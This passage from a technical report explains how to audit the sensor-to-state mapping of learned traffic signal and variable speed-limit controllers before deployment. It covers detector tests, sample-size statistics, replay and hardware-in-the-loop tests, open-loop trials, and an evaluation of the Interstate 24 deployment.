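A guarantee can also come from an assumption about arrivals rather than from the reading. Suppose successive cars on each street arrive at least 10 seconds apart, and each waiting car needs 2.5 seconds of green. A fixed plan could give each street 25 seconds of green in turn, with 5 seconds for each changeover. If the junction started empty, neither queue would exceed five cars, even without detectors. But this guarantee depends on the limit on arrivals. If a diversion brought more traffic, the queues could pass eleven while both detectors still read three.

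### How far to trust a contract

An analyst can prove the correctness condition because it is a mathematical statement about a model, but conformance concerns real equipment, and researchers usually test it on samples. If 300 independent checks find no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a controller that reads its state every second would have 36 violations an hour. Ruling out a rate above one an hour would take about 10,800 independent checks without a violation, and readings taken a second apart at the same junction are far from independent. A conformal bound has the advantage of a stated failure probability, but it too covers only conditions like those in the calibration sample.

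Both kinds of test need ground truth. Miao and colleagues took it from their simulator, and Sun and colleagues took it from a motion-capture system. A junction has neither, so someone has to measure the queues independently. The measurements have to cover long queues and bad weather, because errors are likely to be largest in those conditions and a short measurement campaign is most likely to miss them.

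Some evidence supports the objection that worst-case bounds are too cautious. The shielded robot got stuck more often as its guarantee became stronger, and Estornell and colleagues concede that their method may restrict a system unnecessarily. The delay in the driving experiment was only 2.8%, which suggests that caution need not slow a system much, but the sets used there missed the true state in almost one in eleven test cases. Sets wide enough to include those cases would probably have slowed the car more.

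None of these experiments involved a traffic signal, and a full proof for one would also need a reliable model of arrivals and driver behaviour. A written contract is useful even without that proof. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the sensor quality, delay and operating conditions that a component assumes, along with the properties its output should have. They stress that such a contract is not a formal guarantee by itself. For a camera at a junction, it might specify a count within one car of the truth for queues of up to six, no more than two seconds old, in daylight without heavy rain. They also recommend that components report "unknown" when an assumption fails. The signal could then switch to its ordinary actuated program instead of acting on a count of unknown accuracy.

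## Auditing the mapping at a site before deployment

An audit of the state mapping tests whether the numbers a policy will receive at a particular junction mean what they meant in training. It makes sense to start with desk checks and leave live traffic until the end, because a wrong zone length is much easier to find in a settings file than during a traffic jam.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss | Status |
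|---|---|---|---|
| Settings comparison | Different zone length, delay or reporting interval | Equipment that does not match its settings file | Established between intersections, new against a simulator |
| Ground-truth test | Missed and false calls, swapped lanes | Errors in conditions the test did not include | Established for detectors, new for the whole state |
| Replay | Wrong units, wrong order, vehicles that vanish | Equal errors at both ends of a lane | Count comparison established, the rest a proposal |
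| Sensitivity test | Settings on which the decisions depend | Effects that build up in traffic | Proposal |
| Hardware test | Late or dropped commands | Faults in the real sensors | Established for conventional timing, recent for learned control |
| Open-loop trial | Outages, late data, drifting clocks | Situations that only the learned controller would cause | In use on Interstate 24 |
| Limits, fallback and repeat audits | Faults that appear after launch | Faults that no alarm covers | Established for detectors, otherwise a proposal |

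The sequence as a whole is a proposal that combines tests road agencies already run with checks suggested by the experiments on changed mappings.

### Comparing the settings with the simulator's

The engineer lists everything about the detector configuration that can change a reading. The list includes where each zone begins and ends, which lane and phase it belongs to, any delay or extension, how often the equipment samples, averages and reports, and which clock timestamps the data. Beside each entry, the engineer writes the value that the simulator used in training.

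Some differences are easy to remove. If a camera zone is 20 metres long and the simulator's was 45, the engineer may be able to redraw it. A five-second delay on red is harder to remove because the actuated backup program still needs it. The learned controller therefore needs a separate input without the delay. If the site cannot match the simulator, the developers have to retrain the policy with the site's configuration.

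A typical signal controller has about 74,000 configurable settings, too many to check by hand, and Indiana normally changes about 3,000 of them, according to Day, Brennan and colleagues' *Performance Evaluation of Traffic Sensing and Control Devices* (2011). They worked with a manufacturer on software that reads all the settings through the NTCIP standard, and compared 22 intersections on one road. Five intersections had a one-second red clearance for phases 9 to 16, while the other 17 had none. That difference was unlikely to cause trouble, but engineers had also adjusted other standard settings along the road, including 34 that assign detectors to phases, 16 detector delays and 11 extensions, and any of these could change x.

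The same software could compare a site's settings with a simulator's configuration file, but it would not find a crossed wire or a camera turned by the wind, because the settings would still match.

### Checking the readings against the road

A test car can reveal some mapping faults in minutes. Late at night, when the junction is empty, a technician drives through each lane in turn while a colleague watches x. Only the entries for the lane being driven should change. One pass per lane is usually enough to reveal swapped inputs, or one detector feeding two entries, because these faults affect every vehicle.

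If the car records its exact position, the same passes show where each zone begins. A late signal can look like a misplaced zone, but driving at two speeds separates the two faults. Suppose the zone really begins d metres beyond the planned edge and the signal arrives τ seconds late. At speed v, the reading appears when the car is this far past the planned edge:

d + v · τ

If the distance is 4.5 metres at 5 metres per second and 7 metres at 10 metres per second, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the zone begins 2 metres too late. Ordinary satellite receivers can be off by several metres, so the team needs to use a high-precision receiver or film the car passing marks on the pavement.

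A few passes by one car provide no evidence about trucks, rain or glare. For these, Indiana Department of Transportation's *Procedure for Evaluating Vehicle Detection Performance* (2015) offers a detailed test, which Day and his colleagues at Purdue University helped to develop. It requires 24 continuous hours of operation, two hours of sun with shadows that reach at least 6 feet (1.8 m) into the next lane, and two hours of darkness with wet pavement and headlights. The main limits for a standard detector are:

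| Measure | Yellow and red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Missed calls in 24 hours | 0 | 10 |
| Response time for 85% of changes | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Longest response time | 5 seconds | 1 second |

The detector is allowed up to 20 false calls in 24 hours, excluding those that last half a second or less. The edges of the zone must be within 3 feet (0.9 m) of their intended positions. Counting requires separate approval, and the count error must be at most 10% over the day and over any period that includes 50 vehicles.

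These limits suit actuated control, but an agent that reads its state every second could get five wrong readings during a 5-second response time. The procedure also approves a detector model based on tests at a rural, unlit intersection, so it cannot replace a check of the particular installation. It does not require tests in fog or snow, and in dense fog some cameras lose so much contrast that their software places constant calls.

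Day and colleagues used the method to test wireless magnetometers, which are small battery-powered magnetic sensors set into the pavement. At an intersection in Noblesville, Indiana, they installed the magnetometers in the same zones as loops. Someone checked the video wherever the two disagreed, which let the team evaluate more than 240 hours of data.

The first layout missed some stopped cars because a magnetometer's signal crosses zero at some points as a vehicle passes over it, and a car that stopped at one of those points was not detected. Placing two overlapping sensors about 8 feet (2.4 m) apart near the stop bar solved the problem. A settings comparison would not have revealed the problem, because the sensors were where the plan had put them.

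Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of time, but it won't find vehicles that both sensors missed. Motorcycles made up a disproportionate share of the undetected vehicles in Noblesville, and the loops had similar trouble detecting them. An auditor should therefore also watch some randomly chosen minutes of video in full.

*Evaluating the Performance of Traffic Detection Devices* (2024) describes VideoSync, a tool that California's transportation department (Caltrans) built for this work. It plays video of the road beside a graph of the detector's on/off signal, and the user can jump to each change in the signal to see whether a vehicle caused it. Caltrans had often found that vendors overstated their detectors' accuracy or measured it around midday, when manual checks are easiest.

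The video and the detector record often do not line up, so VideoSync can apply a time offset. Choosing the offset by matching detections to the cars in the video would also hide a real delay in the detector. A safer method is to film a traffic light together with the road and match the moment it turns green to the controller's log, because this comparison does not depend on the detectors.

The last comparison checks x itself against video. For a sample of moments, a reviewer counts the queued vehicles in each lane, using the simulator's definition of a queued vehicle, and works out what x should have been. The video must show the road beyond the detection zone and come from a camera that does not supply the agent. This comparison tests the detectors, the data link and f together, so it does not show which of them caused an error. The separate detector test is therefore still useful.

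### How many vehicles are enough?

If a detector misses a share p of vehicles, independently of one another, the chance that it registers all of n vehicles is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% when n is 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If 299 vehicles pass and the detector misses none, an engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

A good detector can easily fail such a strict test. One that misses a single vehicle in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 299. A larger sample allows a few misses while supporting the same conclusion:

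| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The engineer has to choose a row before the test, because someone who starts with 299 vehicles and adds more after each miss will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time.

A detector can pass a test on the whole junction and still miss many vehicles in one lane. If only 15 of the 299 vehicles use a quiet turning lane, a detector that misses one in ten there has about a 20% chance of registering all 15. Testing each of eight lanes separately by day, by night and in rain would take 24 × 299 = 7,176 vehicles. A quiet lane with 20 vehicles an hour at night would need about 15 hours of night-time video. For such lanes, a city may reasonably settle for showing that the miss rate is below 5%, which takes only 59 vehicles without a miss.

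The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If one parked truck hides ten cars in a row, those ten provide little more evidence than one. Spreading the sample over several days reduces this dependence.

In Mississippi, Uddin and Sultana (2019) recorded detector errors during 20 signal cycles at each of 30 intersections for *Traffic Signal Vehicle Detection, One Size Does Not Fit All*. With a 90-second cycle, that is half an hour per site. They found no statistically significant difference among eight sensor models, though they named four that performed better than the rest. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the models are equally good, because a sample of this size could easily miss a difference that matters to a learned controller.

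### Replaying recorded data

In a replay, developers run a stored log of raw readings through the state computation f offline. In the simplest version, the simulator's virtual detectors produce the log. The field software then computes x from the log, and the result should match the x that the policy received at the same moments in training.

Replaying recorded sensor data through the mapping catches programming errors that detector tests cannot reveal. Müller and colleagues list a scaling constant of 14 for speed, which is consistent with dividing by 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If a camera reported speed in km/h and the code didn't convert it, traffic moving at 50 km/h would produce an entry of about 3.6 instead of 1. The replay also reveals entries in the wrong order and different rules for missing data.

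Engineers can use recorded field data to check vehicle conservation. They count cars in and out, as in a queue estimate, but over a period for which they know the true change in the queue. Suppose a lane is empty at 10 a.m. and again at 11 a.m. If the upstream detector counted 400 cars in that hour and the stop-bar detector counted 380, the counts differ by 20 cars, or 5%. A detector may have miscounted, but cars may also have used a driveway or changed lanes between the detectors, so the engineer should compare totals for the whole approach before concluding that a detector is faulty.

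Plotting the two running totals helps to identify the cause of a gap between them. A gap that grows in proportion to traffic suggests a constant miss rate, while a sudden jump suggests an outage. Day and colleagues plotted 48 hours of running totals for magnetometers and loops at the same place. The daily counts differed by less than 4%, and the gap varied with traffic volume. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the loops, which shared one channel across two lanes. A conservation check cannot reveal that two detectors are missing the same number of cars, because their totals would still agree.

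Finally, the log can be used to compare the values of x with those from training. One measure of the difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values in one set have to move to match the other. For two equally long lists of a single quantity, a program sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between values in the same position. If four queue readings from training are 0, 2, 4 and 10 cars and four from the field are 0, 2, 4 and 6, the distance is (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1 car.

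A short detection zone could produce this pattern, but so could a quiet day. The distance shows that the two sets of numbers differ, but not why. It can also be small when the mapping is wrong. For example, swapping the inputs of two lanes with similar traffic hardly changes the distribution of either entry. Comparing distributions is therefore a good way to decide where to look next, but it isn't enough to confirm that a mapping is correct.

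### Which settings change the decisions?

To find out which differences from the simulator matter, developers can take a recording of every vehicle's position, compute x under several detector configurations, and feed each version to the policy. They might shorten the zones from 45 to 20 metres, delay the readings by 5 seconds, or replace one-second reports with one-minute averages. Zone length deserves particular attention because short zones did the most harm at the median in the sensor tests by Al Rafi and colleagues.

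The share of decisions that a configuration alters can be a misleading measure of its effect. An agent that decides every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, but if it changes the phase every 30 seconds, only 120 of them start a change. A configuration that alters 2% of decisions alters 72 an hour, which might mean a few seconds' difference at a handful of phase changes or a different choice at more than half of the 120. It is more informative to record how much earlier or later each phase change comes and whether the next phase is the same.

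The test has to include the site's exact settings. Travel times in the simulated experiments did not rise steadily as zones became shorter, so good results at 50 and 10 metres would not guarantee a good result at 20.

A recording also does not change in response to the policy's decisions. If the policy ends a green light too early, the recorded cars still drive off as they did when they were recorded. Developers therefore need to repeat the worst cases in a simulator, where each decision affects the queues. The result still depends on how well the simulator represents the site.

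### Testing with a real signal controller

A hardware-in-the-loop test, in which a real signal controller in a laboratory runs simulated traffic, is an established way to test conventional signal timing. Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends testing new timings this way before they reach the street, to avoid costly errors.

Traffic signal controllers normally follow a timing plan or their own actuated logic, whereas a learned policy sends a new command every few seconds. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bed for this kind of control, which connects the SUMO simulator to an Econolite Cobalt controller in a signal cabinet without lights. The software translates each decision into an NTCIP command, checks it for conflicting phases, sends it to the controller, and polls the controller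 ten times a second for the current signal state.

They describe it as the first such test bed for real-time phase control, though *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had already reported a laboratory test in which the rule-based max-pressure method controlled the signals through a different commercial controller. The Minnesota team wanted to know whether the method would work safely with the county's controllers and detector inputs before changing any equipment on the street, according to *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing*, published by the University of Minnesota's transportation centre, CTS.

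The Econolite test shows a delay that a software simulation can leave out. Each phase change involved 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds with every light red, and the software waited 5.18 to 5.20 seconds before accepting another command. It discarded any command that arrived during the wait. This caused no problem for the agents that chose or switched phases, because they acted every 10 seconds. An agent that sends a request every second, as in Lemgo, would lose about five requests at each change. If x includes the last requested phase, it could then contain a request that the controller never received.

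The software added less than a millisecond on average between a decision and its command. The full delay from decision to green light also includes the controller's response and the phase change. This full delay matters because late actions caused the largest median loss of any change Al Rafi and colleagues tested, including faulty sensors.

Zhang and colleagues took the traffic state directly from the simulator, so their test did not check real detectors or f. An auditor could extend it by sending the simulated vehicles' on/off signals to the cabinet's detector inputs. The field software would then read the signals back through the controller and compute x. Any difference from the simulator's x would come from the cabinet, the controller's settings, the link or f. This would reveal a forgotten delay or a wrongly assigned channel before anyone worked on the street. The sensors would still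 need a field test.

### Running the policy without giving it control

In an open-loop trial, the policy receives live data and the software records its decisions, but the existing controller keeps running the signals. A trial that lasts several weeks can reveal problems that short recordings miss, such as a link that fails in the evening rush, a clock that jumps at its daily reset, or a buffer that slowly fills. Because the policy's wrong decisions don't affect the signals, the team can correct a fault and continue.

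Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Control System*, used this method for learned speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Their policy ran in open loop from 1 January 2024 until 8 March, when it took control of the signs. If the policy's behaviour was unsatisfactory, the team refined the algorithm around it.

Decisions recorded in open loop at a traffic signal need careful interpretation. The Lemgo agent's state includes how long it has been requesting its preferred phase. During normal operation, the signal logic soon grants most requests. In open loop, the signal doesn't act on them, so this time could rise to 40 seconds or more, far above its usual values in training. The policy might then behave oddly even though every detector is correct. The Nashville design avoids this problem because the only decision in a controller's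 state is the one its neighbour has just computed, whether or not a sign displays it.

The trial covers only the traffic that the old controller produces, and an error bound calibrated under the old signal plan has the same limit. The first hours of real control are therefore still a test. An engineer should be present and able to switch back to the old controller, and the team should keep comparing x with independent video.

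### Pass limits, fallback and repeat audits

The team can use the sensitivity test to set the pass limits. If an error of one car in a lane shifts phase changes by no more than a second or two, but an error of two cars makes the policy choose a different phase, the limit for that lane is one car. Before collecting the field data, the team should write down these limits and the weather and queue lengths to which they apply, as an informal version of a perception contract.

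The junction also needs a fallback for when a limit fails, and the ordinary actuated program is the natural choice, provided it still has its own zones and delays. Software can switch to it when reports stop arriving, when an entry falls outside its training range, or when the counts in and out of a lane drift too far apart. These alarms would not catch a plausible reading that is wrong in the same way at every detector.

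The switch itself needs a test, because stopping the learned controller does not automatically start another one. In the hardware test bed, the software stops sending commands after repeated communication failures and waits for a manual restart. The software is also the only source of requests for green, so if a street controller had the same arrangement, a software failure would leave it with no requests from any approach. Unplugging the data cable in the laboratory would show whether the detectors take over.

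A passed audit applies only to the configuration tested. Whenever a manufacturer changes the firmware of a camera or radar detector, the Indiana Department of Transportation requires new video evidence, including footage in sun and on a wet night, that the detector still meets the limits on missed and false calls. A learned controller also needs a new audit after other changes, such as a moved camera, a redrawn zone, a new detector delay, a resurfaced road, a retrained policy or a change to f.

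Most changes need only part of the audit. After a technician alters a delay, it may be enough to compare the settings, run a replay and make a few passes with a test car. A program that compares the settings with the approved list every night could also catch unreported changes.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The Nashville system controls speed limits rather than traffic lights, but the same question arises about what its inputs mean. Interstate 24 carries about 160,000 vehicles a day, and signs above the road, roughly half a mile (0.8 km) apart, can lower the speed limit before drivers reach a queue. The system's 67 controllers, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, cover 17 miles (27 km) and all use the same learned policy.

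Every 30 seconds, each controller receives five numbers. Two are the average speed and occupancy from its assigned radar unit, two come from the unit assigned to the next controller upstream, and the fifth is the speed limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. The controller then chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph (48 and 113 km/h), in steps of 10 mph.

The radar units can measure individual vehicles, but the state has them report 30-second averages for each lane to match older sensors elsewhere. Further processing averages the data over 90 seconds to reduce noise. Several conditions on the road differed from those in training:

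| | Training simulation | Interstate 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 8 controllers on 7 miles | 67 controllers on 17 miles |
| New sensor data | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
| Sensor position | At the controller | Up to 0.2 miles (0.3 km) downstream |
| Highest speed limit | The same everywhere | 55 or 65 mph on some stretches |

Before using the policy, the team tested it on a simulated 17-mile road with the real sensor spacing, which covered some of these differences. The data interval changed as the system evolved. On the stretches with lower speed limits, the policy chose limits that were too high in light traffic, and a separate rule had to reduce them. This rule accounted for 16% of westbound decisions during the first six months.

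Other safeguards keep the limit close to the measured traffic speed and prevent a sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. Every new software version goes through about a month of testing on live data, then a checklist of tests with the state's traffic management software. The team had released 16 versions by December 2024.

### How different were the simulated and real data?

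*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* measures the mismatch between simulated and real observations using the Wasserstein distance. It compares every pair among 20 sets of 1,000 observations, ten from separate simulated runs and ten from the westbound peak hour on separate real days. The simulated sets were very close to one another, the real sets were farther apart, and the distances between simulated and real sets were larger than those within either group.

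So the policy's inputs differed from those in simulation by more than ordinary daily variation. The measurement does not show how much of the difference came from the sensors and how much from the traffic, but the cameras described below could help to determine this. Developers could apply the simulator's sensor definition to the vehicles the cameras recorded and compare the result with the radar data from the same minutes. Because the traffic would be identical, any difference would come from the mapping.

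Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy was robust to the mismatch because the safeguards seldom overrode it. At westbound signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, they report that the safeguards left the policy's choice unchanged 98.4% of the time over the whole day and 93.0% in the peak. The eastbound peak figure was 86.5%.

This is good evidence that the policy mostly followed the operating rules, but weak evidence that its inputs were right, because the rule that matches limits to traffic speed uses the same radar data as the policy. If traffic is moving at 25 mph but the radar reads 55, the policy may choose a 60 mph limit, and the rule would not flag it.

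### What the separate cameras revealed

On a 4.2-mile (6.8 km) stretch of the same road, 276 high-definition cameras on tall poles track individual vehicles. The speed-limit system does not use these cameras, so the team could check the system's decisions against an independent record. The comparison covered seven westbound controllers from 6 to 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as correct if a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two signs and the sign before the slow traffic had shown 30 mph as the vehicle passed. They counted a 30 mph limit as a false warning if the vehicle never slowed to 40 mph or less afterward.

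| Algorithm and input | Source used to judge it | Slow traffic with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, camera data averaged over all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The policy missed 2.0% of the cases in which it should have given a warning when judged by its own radar data, but 11.4% when judged by camera data with a resolution of 4 seconds and about 32 metres. Averaging can cause this gap. If traffic moves at 50 mph for a minute and at 20 mph for the next half-minute, with the same number of cars in each half-minute, the 90-second average is 40 mph. The policy receives that average, and an evaluation based on the same averages finds no slow traffic to warn about.

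The error did not always make the policy look better, because the radar also overcounted the policy's false warnings. An evaluation that uses the same sensors as the controller can overstate or understate the controller's performance, so an engineer cannot correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

The last row is a sensitivity test on recorded traffic. When the team gave the same policy finer speed data, correct warnings rose by 5.4 percentage points. The change from its usual input helped because the policy gained enough from the fresher information. The result applies only to warnings on one short stretch of road on June mornings, for virtual vehicles that the team reconstructed from smoothed camera data. It does not show how drivers would have responded to the different limits.

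### What the crash figures can support

The team also compared crashes in the year before and the year after 20 June 2023, when the signs began to vary the speed limit. It called the system "active" when a sign showed a limit below its maximum.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| System active | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

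Crashes fell by 14% when the system was active and rose by 12% when it was inactive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes would probably have increased without the system. Their abstract reports a 26% reduction, which does not appear in these results. They may have added the 14% fall to the 12% rise, but that sum does not measure a reduction in crashes. The combined active and inactive rate was 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

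Over a year, the active rates amount to about 221 and 190 crashes. If crashes are independent, that difference of 31 is about 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, fell from about 86 to 43. That drop is nearly four standard deviations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although other changes on the road could have contributed.

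The first year had no variable limits, so the team divided it into active and inactive periods by running its radar data through the algorithm to work out when the system would have been active. The count includes only crashes that appeared in the traffic centre's records and caused congestion visible in the radar data. A change in the radar's accuracy between the two years could therefore have altered both how many crashes were counted and which period each was assigned to.

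The figures also do not isolate the effect of the learned policy, because the team combined its results with those of the older rules. Those rules controlled the signs until 8 March 2024, so the policy controlled them for only about three and a half of the twelve months after the launch.
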